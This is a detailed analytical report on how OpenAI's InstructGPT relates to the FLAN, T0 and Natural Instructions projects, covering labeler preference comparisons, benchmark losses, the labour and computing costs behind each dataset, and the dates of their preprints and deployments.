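FLAN and T0 can't have influenced the first version of InstructGPT. OpenAI deployed that version in January 2021, three months before the first Natural Instructions paper, eight months before FLAN and nine months before T0. The academic teams knew of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI had not published a method for them to copy.

The citations in the 2022 paper also point to separate development. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their method "follows that of" the 2019 and 2020 papers on human preferences. They cited FLAN, T0, Natural Instructions and UnifiedQA as related research, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 data for comparison with InstructGPT. The announcement also lists FLAN and T0 as related work.

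The academic papers could still have influenced the models OpenAI trained after they were published, since the InstructGPT paper doesn't date its final training runs. But labelers wrote most of the prompts with demonstrations, and Ouyang and colleagues attributed the large number of labeler-written prompts to the start of the project, when labelers were writing instructions with solved examples. FLAN and T0 therefore probably had little influence on the supervised data.

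Both lines of work drew on the same earlier research, especially GPT-3 and its few-shot prompts. OpenAI also had some experience with multitask training on public datasets. The final reward model began as a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 fine-tuned on nine such datasets, at least six of which were also in FLAN's collection. Ouyang and colleagues said that they used this starting point "mostly for historical reasons", and that starting from plain GPT-3 or from a supervised model gave similar results.

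## InstructGPT compared with models tuned on FLAN and T0 data

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN's data and, separately, on T0's. Labelers then compared the resulting models with OpenAI's own on customers' prompts. Every model started from GPT-3, so this comparison avoids the differences between base models that complicate comparisons of FLAN with T0.

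### Tuning GPT-3 on the academic data

OpenAI counted 1.2 million examples in the FLAN data and 96 million in the data for T0++, the version of T0 trained on the largest mixture. The researchers sampled 1 million of the T0++ examples to keep the amount of training data similar for the two models.

OpenAI tried two learning rates for each dataset and used its reward model to score saved versions of each model on validation prompts. The best version for each dataset had trained on 896,000 examples, about 70 times the number of demonstrations in the supervised stage of InstructGPT. The FLAN model's scores had stopped improving after roughly 400,000 examples, so more training probably wouldn't have helped. This method was fairly generous to the FLAN and T0 models, since it picked the versions most likely to please OpenAI's labelers. OpenAI had chosen its own supervised model the same way.

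### What labelers preferred

All models in the table have 175 billion parameters, and the margins are 95% confidence intervals. "InstructGPT" here means the final model, trained with reinforcement learning.

| Model | Compared with | Labelers preferred the first model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN data | Supervised model | 29.8 ± 2% |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0 data | Supervised model | 26.8 ± 2% |
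| InstructGPT | Supervised model | 73.4 ± 2% |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 tuned on FLAN data | 78 ± 4% |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 tuned on T0 data | 79 ± 4% |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt | 71 ± 4% |

The FLAN and T0 models lost about 70% of comparisons with the supervised model, so they were clearly worse, though Ouyang and colleagues described them as "slightly worse". The margins of error for FLAN and T0 overlap, so the experiment doesn't establish which dataset was better.

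Labelers also rated each output from 1 to 7. On these customers' requests, the FLAN and T0 models, trained on nearly 900,000 academic examples, scored higher than plain GPT-3 and about the same as GPT-3 with a good few-shot prompt. Two of the researchers had found that prompt in a competition, after each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3.

OpenAI's announcement mentioned only InstructGPT's comparison with the FLAN and T0 models, and concluded that academic tasks don't fully represent how people use deployed models. InstructGPT differs from those models in both its training data and its use of reinforcement learning. The supervised model is a better comparison because, like the FLAN and T0 models, it was trained without reinforcement learning. It also beat them, which shows that OpenAI's 12,725 demonstrations prepared GPT-3 for these prompts much better than the academic examples did.

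### OpenAI's two explanations

Ouyang and colleagues' first explanation was that researchers design public datasets around tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification and question answering. Customers mostly wanted something else. Labelers sorted the customer prompts in the reward model's dataset into these types:

| Type of request | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | Write a short story about a bear at the beach |
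| Open question answering | 12.4% | Who built the Statue of Liberty? |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | Suggest ten science fiction books to read next |
| Chat | 8.4% | Continue a conversation with a sarcastic chatbot |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | Make a very formal text more light-hearted |
| Summarization | 4.2% | Summarize a text for a second-grade student |
| Classification | 3.5% | Rate how sarcastic a text is, and explain the rating |
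| Other | 3.5% | Look something up on Google |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% | Give the moral of the story provided |
| Extraction | 1.9% | List the place names in an article |

Classification and the two kinds of question answering make up about 18% of the requests, while generation and brainstorming make up about 57%. Even the classification example asks for an explanation, and a model trained to pick from a list of labels would have had little practice writing one. *REFINE-AF* (2025), a later paper on training models with generated instructions, also describes the tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions as skewed towards classification.

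This makes the first explanation plausible, but the paper doesn't break down the preference rates by type of request. If the FLAN model had tied with the supervised model on classification and question answering and won about 25% of the other comparisons, its overall rate would have matched the one OpenAI observed, but so would many other combinations.

The second explanation was that public datasets rarely contain a wide variety of the kinds of inputs real users would send. Ouyang and colleagues didn't measure variety or test the two explanations separately. They thought the most broadly capable model would be trained on both academic tasks and the kinds of inputs users send.

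### What each stage added

After the supervised stage, labelers ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt. Ranking nine outputs gives 36 pairwise comparisons, so this was an efficient way to collect data for the reward model. During reinforcement learning, the final models also trained on some of GPT-3's original training text, which hardly changed labelers' preferences but reduced the drops in performance on public benchmarks.

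Ouyang and colleagues plotted how often labelers preferred each model's outputs to those of the largest supervised model, for all three model sizes. From worst to best, the models were plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, GPT-3 with supervised training, and GPT-3 trained with reinforcement learning. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at every size, and even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3.

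The supervised stage's share of the gain can be estimated for the largest model. The reward model's loss assumes that a difference in score d produces a preference rate p = σ(d), and reversing this gives

d = log[ p / (1 − p) ]

InstructGPT's 85% win rate against GPT-3 corresponds to a log-odds difference of 1.73, and its 73.4% win rate against the supervised model corresponds to 1.01. The remaining 0.72, about two-fifths of the total, is the supervised stage's share. Given the margins of error, that share could be anywhere from about a quarter to just over half.

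The estimate is rough because the preference rates aren't fully consistent with a single scale. InstructGPT's 71% against prompted GPT-3 corresponds to log-odds of only 0.90, which would make prompted GPT-3 slightly better than the supervised model, whereas the paper ranks it lower. The margins of error are wide enough to explain this. Still, the supervised stage seems to have improved much less on a well-prompted GPT-3 than on a plain one.

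The later stages also took more computation. Training the largest supervised model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computation), and the final InstructGPT took 60. Both are small compared with the 3,640 used to train GPT-3.

### Did the test favor OpenAI's models?

The test set contained 3,196 prompts from customers who were not in the training data. Like the customer prompts used in training, these prompts had been submitted to InstructGPT models in the Playground. OpenAI's models had therefore trained on similar requests, unlike the FLAN and T0 models. Tk-Instruct, an academic model, had a similar advantage when Wang and colleagues tested models on Super-NaturalInstructions. It beat InstructGPT on tasks laid out like its own training data.

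The labelers could also have favored OpenAI. The same team of about 40 contractors wrote the demonstrations, ranked the outputs and carried out the main evaluations. For the evaluations, OpenAI suggested that they settle borderline cases by asking which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. A model trained on one-word answers would probably do badly by that standard. However, the criteria differed from those used in training, since labelers put truthfulness and avoiding harm ahead of helpfulness in the final evaluations.

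To test whether the results depended on its original labelers, OpenAI hired others from the same two suppliers who had produced none of the training data and had not taken the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labelers. OpenAI also divided the original labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the preferences of labelers in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of labelers in the group left out 69.6% of the time. The results were therefore not just due to the tastes of the people who wrote the training data, although the new labelers presumably worked from similar instructions.

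To test whether the choice of prompts affected the results, Ouyang and colleagues used prompts that customers had sent to plain GPT-3. These were often text for the model to continue, such as the start of a story or a list of baby names. The results didn't change significantly, though InstructGPT did slightly worse at the larger sizes.

Both replies concern InstructGPT's advantage over GPT-3. The paper reports ratings for the FLAN and T0 models only on prompts sent to InstructGPT models, so it does not show whether models tuned on the academic data would have done better on other prompts.

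### Losses on public benchmarks

OpenAI's models also got worse at some academic tasks, which the researchers called an "alignment tax". The table shows results for the 175-billion-parameter models. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and many DROP questions require counting or comparing numbers. Both are scored by F1, translation by BLEU, and HellaSwag and RTE by accuracy.

| Dataset | GPT-3 | Supervised model | Reinforcement learning without original text | InstructGPT |
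|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English, zero-shot | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag, zero-shot | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| RTE, zero-shot | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | 66.8 |

Ouyang and colleagues attributed these losses to reinforcement learning. That is mostly true for translation, but the supervised stage alone accounts for nearly all of the zero-shot loss on DROP. That stage also lowered zero-shot scores on both reading-comprehension datasets at all three model sizes. On SQuADv2, the smallest model lost 15 points and the largest about 7.

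With solved examples in the prompt, the largest supervised model did as well as GPT-3 on DROP. It could apparently still answer the questions, and without examples it may have lost points for answering in a sentence when a few words were expected. F1 penalises extra words, even if a customer might not mind them.

Ouyang and colleagues used customers' prompts to compare GPT-3 tuned on FLAN or T0 data with GPT-3 tuned on their own data. They didn't publish scores on academic benchmarks for the models tuned on FLAN and T0 data.

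### Later comparisons

A fairer test would tune separate copies of one base model on similar amounts of each kind of data, without reinforcement learning, and compare them on academic tasks and on requests that neither side had collected. The judges would have no connection to any of the models. Nobody outside OpenAI could run this exact test, because OpenAI kept its demonstrations and customer prompts private.

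*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to tune GPT-3 on 50,000 examples of T0's data, and did the same with Super-NaturalInstructions. It compared these models with text-davinci-001, the InstructGPT model trained without reinforcement learning. On 119 unseen Super-NaturalInstructions tasks, given only the task definitions, text-davinci-001 scored 40.8 ROUGE-L, the T0-tuned GPT-3 scored 37.9, and the GPT-3 tuned on other Super-NaturalInstructions tasks scored 49.5. Tuning on OpenAI's data thus worked slightly better than tuning on T0's, even on academic tasks, but worse than tuning on data in the same format as the test.

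The team also wrote 252 new instructions of the kind a user might give, and rated the models' answers themselves. Text-davinci-001 again did much better than the models tuned on public data. This supports OpenAI's result with prompts and judges from outside the company, and without reinforcement learning. However, the judges weren't neutral, because one of the models they rated was their own. They also didn't test FLAN's data.

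That model is relevant to OpenAI's second explanation because the variety of its training data seems to have made up for many errors. The team had GPT-3 generate 52,445 instructions, starting from 175 tasks written by people, and then tuned GPT-3 on the results. Only 54% of a sample of 200 examples were valid in every part. Even so, the model scored 39.9 on the academic tasks, 2 points above the T0-tuned GPT-3. On the user-style instructions, it was far ahead of the models tuned on public data and only 5 percentage points behind text-davinci-001.

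In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) made a broader comparison by tuning the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's base model, on several datasets. They measured the tuned models' accuracy on the MMLU exam. They also had GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, judge the models' answers to 805 open-ended prompts against those of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning. In the table, Flan V2 is a sample of the Flan Collection, Open Assistant contains conversations written by people, and ShareGPT contains users' prompts with answers from chatbots.

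| Tuning data | MMLU | Preferred to text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | Not tested |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.7 | 4.2% |
| Flan V2 | 50.6 | 3.2% |
| Open Assistant | 43.3 | 58.1% |
| ShareGPT | 49.3 | 70.5% |
| Four human-written datasets, including Flan V2 and Open Assistant | 50.2 | 35.0% |
| The same four, plus three with answers from OpenAI's models | 49.3 | 56.5% |

The academic datasets improved exam scores but were almost useless for open-ended requests, much as OpenAI had found. The size of the gap is less certain, because GPT-4's preferences correlated strongly with the number of different tokens in an answer, and the answers in Open Assistant are nearly seven times as long as those in Flan V2. The mixtures did well on both tests, as Ouyang and colleagues had expected of a model trained on both kinds of data. Adding academic data had a drawback, though, as the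 human-written mixture did much worse on open-ended prompts than Open Assistant alone.

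## The human work behind the datasets, and its cost

The academic teams mostly wrote instructions for answers that already existed, while OpenAI paid people to write the answers too.

| Dataset | Who wrote what | People | Amount | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Instructions | Researchers rewrote instructions meant for crowd workers | Members of a team of four | 61 tasks | Part of their research work |
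| FLAN | Google researchers wrote templates | Members of a team of nine | About 620 templates | Part of their jobs |
| T0 | Volunteers wrote prompts | 36, from 24 institutions in 8 countries | 2,073 prompts, about 313 of them used for T0 | None from the project |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | Researchers and students contributed tasks with instructions | 88 | 1,616 tasks | Apparently none |
| InstructGPT, supervised stage | Contractors wrote demonstrations and most of the prompts | About 40 | 12,725 training examples | Paid |

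The amounts aren't directly comparable. Wang and colleagues listed 14,378 instructions for InstructGPT, but that is the number of prompts with demonstrations, including validation prompts, and many prompts shared an instruction. FLAN's 620 templates were used for about 1.2 million examples, or nearly 2,000 per template.

The number of contributors also leaves out some of the work. Some of the 88 contributors to Super-NaturalInstructions were Arizona State University students who wrote tasks as a class project. One or two other contributors reviewed each submission, usually in four to six rounds over several days. Crowd workers then looked for typos and unclear wording in the English tasks, and one of the researchers revised the definitions in response.

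### Answers that others had paid for

A template can take minutes to write because somebody else has already supplied the inputs and answers. To build SNLI, one of the NLI datasets in FLAN's collection, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues recruited about 2,500 workers through Mechanical Turk (*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, 2015). Each worker read the caption of a photo, without seeing the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the researchers' own examples were "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch".

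Workers wrote the hypotheses for entailment, neutral and contradiction, so they supplied the labels as they wrote. The dataset has 570,152 sentence pairs.

Using captions also made the labels clearer. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradict each other only if both are about the same event. Workers could assume that two captions of one photo described the same event.

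Four more people then labelled each of about 57,000 pairs, adding nearly 228,000 judgments. Bowman and colleagues caught some workers guessing at random, deleted their answers and restricted the job to about 30 workers they trusted. At least three of the five labels matched for 98% of these pairs, and all five matched for 58%.

The original captions also came from crowd workers, who had described about 30,000 photos for an earlier project. A Google researcher who wrote a template for SNLI in 2021 thus relied on two earlier rounds of crowd work.

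Later prices give a rough idea of what SNLI would cost to replace. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) reports paying $0.30 or $0.40 per hypothesis. At those rates, SNLI's hypotheses would cost between $171,000 and $228,000, not counting the extra labels or any platform fees. Bowman and colleagues may well have paid less five years earlier. FLAN used at most 30,000 examples per dataset, about 5% of SNLI's training set, so most of this labor never went into FLAN.

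Mishra and colleagues also reused answers that crowd workers had written at the intermediate steps of building a dataset. Every dataset stored these answers differently. Extracting them was the slowest part of the project and took from half an hour to 24 hours per task.

### How OpenAI hired and supervised its labelers

OpenAI had worked out many of its methods on the 2020 summarization project. Stiennon and colleagues hired labelers through Upwork, a freelancing site, and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. New labelers compared summaries in paid training, and sometimes saw immediately which one the researchers preferred and why. OpenAI kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

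OpenAI continued to supervise the labelers after training them. Between 10% and 20% of the questions each labeler answered came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare labelers. Labelers could ask questions in a chat room and during office hours, and sometimes discussed disagreements with a researcher by video call. OpenAI dismissed the labelers who performed worst.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 people through Upwork and Scale AI. Customers' prompts could include violent, sexual or political material, so the screening concentrated on how candidates handled it. They had to:

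- flag sensitive text, which OpenAI checked against the researchers' own labels
- rank model outputs, which it also checked against the researchers' choices
- write answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7
- name the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech

OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement on the first two and an average score of 6 on the third, but these weren't strict cutoffs, and the final choice was partly subjective. It included the last question because it wanted a team that could recognize what many different groups would find offensive, but could not legally hire by demographic criteria.

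Ouyang and colleagues kept the team of labelers small to stay in close contact with people who worked full-time. The researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They noted that the models were therefore trained partly on their own preferences. They thanked 39 labelers by name in the paper's acknowledgements.

In a small team, a few people can also end up doing most of the work. *WebGPT* (2021), about an OpenAI model that answers questions by searching the web, reports that five of the 56 contractors who supplied its human data produced about half of it. If InstructGPT's labelers divided their work as unevenly, a few people's habits could have strongly affected the demonstrations.

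### How often labelers agreed

Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3%. Random guessing between two outputs would give about 50%. Screening therefore doesn't seem to have been necessary for this level of agreement, though it may have improved the handling of sensitive prompts.

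The researchers were no more consistent. On the summarization project, they agreed with one another 73% of the time in the main comparison, but about 95% of the time on cases they had discussed. Much of the disagreement may have come from people noticing different things rather than from lasting differences in taste.

Agreement with the researchers also rose, from 72% to 77%, when Stiennon and colleagues took the most common choice of three labelers. Even so, both projects usually collected one judgment per comparison, in InstructGPT's case because of cost. The summarization team wanted to label as many comparisons as possible, and found that discarding the work of labelers with lower agreement did not improve the reward model.

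All these rates are for choosing between outputs. Demonstrations are harder to check because two labelers can write equally good answers with few words in common.

### What is known about pay

OpenAI paid the summarization labelers by the hour. Ouyang and colleagues did not publish a pay rate for the InstructGPT labelers. In a voluntary, anonymous survey, 17 of the 19 labelers who responded agreed that their pay was fair, and the other two were neutral. This result is mildly reassuring, but more than half the team did not respond, and people may hesitate to complain to a client.

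Pay on other projects of the time gives some idea of market rates. *SQuALITY* (2022) reports paying Upwork freelancers $13 for each writing task and $8 for each review, and students $20 an hour. *WANLI* (2022), a dataset of NLI examples that a model drafted and people corrected, aimed to pay at least $15 an hour, and its median worker earned $22.72. Rates for InstructGPT could have been lower, since many of its labelers lived in Southeast Asia. In the survey, more identified as Filipino or Bangladeshi than as American.

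In January 2023, *Time* magazine reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labeling violent and sexual text for OpenAI, which wanted the labels for a tool to detect such text. Their employer was a company called Sama. OpenAI hired InstructGPT's labelers through other suppliers to write and rank answers, so the Kenyan wages are not evidence of their pay.

### An estimate of the hours

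Neither Google nor OpenAI published how long the writing took, so the figures below are this report's estimates. They depend heavily on the assumptions in the table.

| Work | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN: 620 templates for 62 datasets | 62 hours (10 minutes to understand each dataset, then 5 minutes per template) | 372 hours (6 hours per dataset) |
| InstructGPT: 12,725 training examples with demonstrations | About 640 hours (3 minutes each) | About 3,200 hours (15 minutes each) |
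| SNLI: 570,152 hypotheses | About 4,800 hours (30 seconds each) | About 19,000 hours (2 minutes each) |

The high estimate for FLAN is based on figures from Natural Instructions. Mishra and colleagues estimated that a task took up to 15 minutes to understand, 45 minutes to put into their format, 3 hours to revise and 2 hours to supply with missing examples and explanations, for a total of up to 6 hours. The FLAN estimate leaves out the time to extract examples because FLAN's datasets were already in a common catalogue. It is probably too high, since Wang and colleagues found that FLAN's instructions averaged only about 8 words.

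For InstructGPT, the high case uses the average time for a demonstration in *WebGPT*. Those contractors had to search the web for each answer, so most of InstructGPT's demonstrations probably took less time. The low case allows 3 minutes for each demonstration, including the prompt where the labeler supplied it. Even 3 minutes could be too long for examples that shared an instruction, because adding another labeled tweet to a list takes only seconds.

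SNLI's range is a guess based on the length of the hypotheses, which average about eight tokens. It covers only the writing of those sentences.

Even with such wide ranges, writing FLAN's templates took less time than writing OpenAI's demonstrations, and SNLI alone probably took longer than both. FLAN needed little new labor because it used dozens of existing datasets.

The demonstrations weren't very expensive either. The low case comes to about $9,500 at *WANLI*'s target pay of $15 an hour, and the high case to about $72,000 at its median of $22.72. These figures leave out screening, training, suppliers' fees and the researchers' time. Forty people working 40 hours a week could have finished even the high case in two weeks.

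Ranking outputs for the reward model probably took longer. *WebGPT* reports that a comparison took 10 minutes on average. If ranking the outputs for one InstructGPT prompt took 5 to 10 minutes, the 33,207 training prompts would have taken 2,800 to 5,500 hours.

### The cost of computing

Wei and colleagues took about 60 hours to tune FLAN on a TPUv3 with 128 cores, or about 7,680 core-hours. They needed a similar run for each task cluster they tested.

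InstructGPT's computing figures use a different unit, the petaflop/s-day. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. A common approximation for converting FLAN's run is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token:

6 × 137 billion × 245.76 million ≈ 2.0 × 10²⁰ operations ≈ 2.3 petaflop/s-days

That is about half of the 4.9 petaflop/s-days used to train OpenAI's largest supervised model. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken over 700 times as much compute as that supervised training. Ouyang and colleagues said that collecting their data and running all their training, including experiments, cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent to train GPT-3.

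Anyone who already had a very large base model could therefore afford to tune it. A university team without such a model could still write templates or collect demonstrations, but it had to use smaller models or borrow computing time, as the T0 team did from Google.

### Instructions written by models

By 2022, researchers had begun using models to do some of the writing. *WANLI* paid people $0.12 to check, correct and label an example that a model had drafted, which is about 19 seconds of work at the median hourly rate. Two people handled each example, so the total was $0.24, less than the $0.30 or $0.40 that a single handwritten hypothesis had cost in 2020. But workers often simplified the examples and brought back familiar flaws of handwritten NLI data, so the team used a revision only when both people had revised the example.

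Self-Instruct reduced the human share of the work much further in December 2022, because people wrote only the 175 tasks that GPT-3 started from. In March 2023, a team at Stanford used the same tasks to build Alpaca, a tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. They paid OpenAI less than $500 to generate about 52,000 examples with text-davinci-003, or about one cent per example. By the estimates above, an InstructGPT demonstration cost $0.75 to $5.70 in wages.

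The Stanford team paid only to run text-davinci-003. OpenAI had already paid the labelers whose comparisons helped train that model. Similarly, Bowman and colleagues had paid for SNLI's hypotheses six years before Google's researchers wrote templates for the dataset.

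## The dates, and how long each step took

The Natural Instructions preprint appeared in April 2021, and OpenAI announced InstructGPT 284 days later, in January 2022. FLAN and T0 both came out in between. But OpenAI's customers were using an instruction-following model before any of those papers appeared, so the order of events depends on whether one compares publication dates or dates of first use.

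A preprint is a paper made public before a journal or conference publishes it. Researchers in this field usually post preprints on arXiv, a public server that records when each version was submitted. In the table, EMNLP and ACL are conferences on language research, and ICLR and NeurIPS are conferences on machine learning. A dash means that a step doesn't apply or that its date is unclear.

| Work | First preprint | Revisions | Conference | Code or model release | Use by customers |
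|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| decaNLP | 20 June 2018 | None | — | Code, with the paper | — |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | — | NeurIPS 2020 | — | June 2020 (limited beta) |
| Prompt tuning | 18 April 2021 | 2 September 2021 | EMNLP, decision 25 August 2021 | — | — |
| Natural Instructions | 18 April 2021 | 3 September and 16 October 2021, 14 March 2022 | ACL 2022 | — | — |
| CrossFit | Probably 18 April 2021 | — | EMNLP, decision 25 August 2021 | Code repository created 17 April 2021 | — |
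| FLAN | 3 September 2021 | 5 October, 4 November and 2 December 2021, 8 February 2022 | ICLR, decision 24 January 2022 | Code, some time after the first preprint | — |
| T0 | 15 October 2021 | 13 December 2021, 17 March 2022 | ICLR, decision 24 January 2022 | PromptSource repository created 19 May 2021 | — |
| InstructGPT | 27 January 2022 (OpenAI's website), 4 March 2022 (arXiv) | None on arXiv | NeurIPS 2022 | — | January 2021 (beta), 27 January 2022 (default) |

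### The intervals between preprints

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| decaNLP | Natural Instructions | 1,033 |
| Natural Instructions | FLAN | 138 |
| FLAN | T0 | 42 |
| T0 | InstructGPT becomes OpenAI's default | 104 |
| InstructGPT becomes the default | InstructGPT paper on arXiv | 36 |

McCann and colleagues posted decaNLP in June 2018, and Natural Instructions appeared 78% of the way from then to OpenAI's switch to InstructGPT as the default. Between the two papers, OpenAI opened GPT-3 to a limited group of users in June 2020, according to AIwire's *Latest OpenAI GPT-3 Research Finds That Larger Models Not Always Best* (2022). Natural Instructions appeared about 10 months after that, FLAN about 15, and T0 about 16, and OpenAI made the switch after about 19.

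The last interval in the table is misleading. AIwire reported that OpenAI released the InstructGPT paper on 27 January, the same day as the announcement. The final version of the FLAN paper, posted on 8 February, supports this because it cites a copy of the InstructGPT paper on OpenAI's website. The 36 days are therefore just the delay before the paper appeared on arXiv, and the wait between the T0 and InstructGPT papers was 104 days, not 140.

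### Three preprints and one conference rule

Lester and colleagues submitted the prompt-tuning paper to arXiv at 03:19 UTC on 18 April 2021, and Mishra and colleagues submitted Natural Instructions at 08:44 UTC the same day. In California, the first submission fell on the evening of 17 April and the second on 18 April.

CrossFit almost certainly followed on the same day, 18 April. Ecosyste.ms dates its code repository to 18:50 UTC on 17 April, but the paper's arXiv number is better evidence, because arXiv numbers papers in roughly the order they arrive. Natural Instructions is 82 places after prompt tuning and arrived about five and a half hours later. CrossFit is another 62 places on, so at the same rate it would have arrived at about 12:50 UTC.

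A conference rule probably explains the cluster. EMNLP's *Third and Final Call for Papers* set 17 April as the start of an anonymity period, during which authors planning to submit a paper could not post a version with their names on it. EMNLP's deadlines were at 23:59 in the time zone 12 hours behind UTC, or 11:59 UTC the next day. If the anonymity period followed the same convention, the prompt-tuning paper met the cutoff with more than eight hours to spare and Natural Instructions with about three. The estimated time for CrossFit is nearly an hour after the cutoff, but the estimate is too rough to show that the paper missed it.

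Prompt tuning and CrossFit both appeared at EMNLP that November, and Natural Instructions appeared at ACL the following year. Mishra and colleagues may have tried EMNLP first, since they posted their first revision nine days after EMNLP sent out its decisions, but they could have had other reasons for revising it then. The shared date is poor evidence that the three teams finished their research at the same time, because some may have had results weeks earlier and waited for the deadline to write them up.

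A similar deadline fell within the 42 days between the FLAN and T0 preprints. ICLR stopped accepting papers at the end of 5 October 2021 UTC. Wei and colleagues posted a much larger second version of the FLAN paper less than 22 hours earlier. The T0 paper by Sanh and colleagues also appeared at ICLR, so they must have submitted a full version by the deadline, at most 33 days after FLAN's first preprint, even though their own preprint didn't appear until 15 October.

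### Counting by deployment

OpenAI dated the deployment of its first InstructGPT version (a model with supervised training only) to January 2021. It also wrote on 27 January 2022 that the models had been in beta for "more than a year". If both statements are exact, customers gained access between 1 and 26 January 2021. That gives these intervals:

| From the first deployment to | Days |
|---|---|
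| Natural Instructions preprint | 82 to 107 |
| FLAN preprint | 220 to 245 |
| T0 preprint | 262 to 287 |
| InstructGPT becomes the default | 366 to 391 |

InstructGPT moves from last to first if dated by its deployment. Ordering the papers by conference date instead puts Natural Instructions after FLAN and T0.

| Date used | Order |
|---|---|
| First public paper | Natural Instructions, FLAN, T0, InstructGPT |
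| Conference | FLAN and T0 together (April 2022), Natural Instructions (May 2022), InstructGPT (late 2022) |
| First use by customers, or first paper if there were no customers | InstructGPT, Natural Instructions, FLAN, T0 |

The last row favors OpenAI, because the academic models also existed for a while before anyone outside their teams heard of them. Mishra and colleagues would have preceded OpenAI's deployment if they had tuned BART on instructions about three months before posting their paper, which is possible. FLAN would have to have worked more than seven months before its preprint, which seems unlikely. T0 can't have come first, because BigScience opened only in late April 2021 and T0's base model was one of the adapted T5 models from the prompt-tuning project.

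Deployment dates are the right ones for working out who had a working model first, but they are less useful for tracing influence, because OpenAI didn't publish a full account of its training method until 104 days after the T0 preprint.

News coverage of the January 2022 announcement made InstructGPT seem newer than it was. AIwire introduced it as a newly released model and mentioned only later that it had been in beta for over a year. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic* explained more clearly that OpenAI had tried the models with selected customers the year before. On 27 January, OpenAI changed its customers' default model. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, told AIwire that the older GPT-3 models would stay available.

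### Five versions of the FLAN paper

People usually cite FLAN as a September 2021 paper, but they probably read the last version, from February 2022. Wei and colleagues listed their changes with each revision.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 September 2021 | First preprint |
| 2 | 5 October 2021 | Tuning with solved examples, the check for overlap with pretraining data, more test results |
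| 3 | 4 November 2021 | A corrected size for the pretraining corpus, 2.49 trillion tokens instead of 2.81 trillion |
| 4 | 2 December 2021 | The experiment that replaced instructions with dataset names, sample outputs, newer related work |
| 5 | 8 February 2022 | The dataset-name experiment moved to the main text, another Google model added for comparison |

The final version of the FLAN paper discusses both T0 and InstructGPT, but the first version came out before either paper. The FLAN team probably added the references to T0 in version 4, when it included preprints that had come out since its own, and must have added the reference to the InstructGPT paper in version 5.

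The headline result also changed, from FLAN beating zero-shot GPT-3 on 19 of 25 tasks in the original abstract to 20 in the final one. A thread on a Google developer forum, *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners (by Google Research)*, preserves the original abstract. The extra win came from a change in the TriviaQA test set, not an improvement in the model. Wei and colleagues had first tested FLAN on 11,313 questions, but OpenAI had used a subset of 7,993 for GPT-3. For version 2, Wei and colleagues ran FLAN on the same subset, and it beat GPT-3.

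A more important change to the FLAN abstract concerns why instruction tuning works. The original abstract named the number of tasks and the size of the model as the key factors. The final one adds natural-language instructions, but the experiment behind that claim appeared only in December, 90 days after FLAN's first preprint and 48 days after T0's. T0's first preprint therefore could not take the experiment into account, and Webson and Pavlick had already published their doubts about whether models use the meaning of prompts. Dating the whole FLAN paper to September would wrongly place the experiment before T0.

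The paper stated that the code for loading FLAN's training data was public, but one reader in the thread followed the link and found nothing there, so the statement doesn't establish when the code was released. A later message reported that the code was up. The thread also quotes a passage that calls the base model "Base LM" rather than LaMDA-PT, the name used in later versions.

Natural Instructions changed over an even longer period. Its fourth version came 330 days after its first, so the BART scores in that 2022 version may differ from those readers saw in April 2021. The paper also had a new title by then, but FLAN's reference list has the old one, *Natural Instructions: Benchmarking Generalization to New Tasks from Natural Language Instructions*. The second version of Natural Instructions reached arXiv about four hours after FLAN's first preprint, so a reader who sees only its date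 could mistake it for a response to FLAN.

arXiv holds only the March 2022 version of the InstructGPT paper, so readers there won't find the changes made for the conference. Some are small. For example, the preprint's abstract refers to prompts sent through "the OpenAI API", which became "a language model API" in the conference abstract.

### When the work began

A preprint date marks the end of a project, or at least of its first phase, and the four projects overlapped. The 42 days between the FLAN and T0 preprints are therefore not the time it took to build T0.

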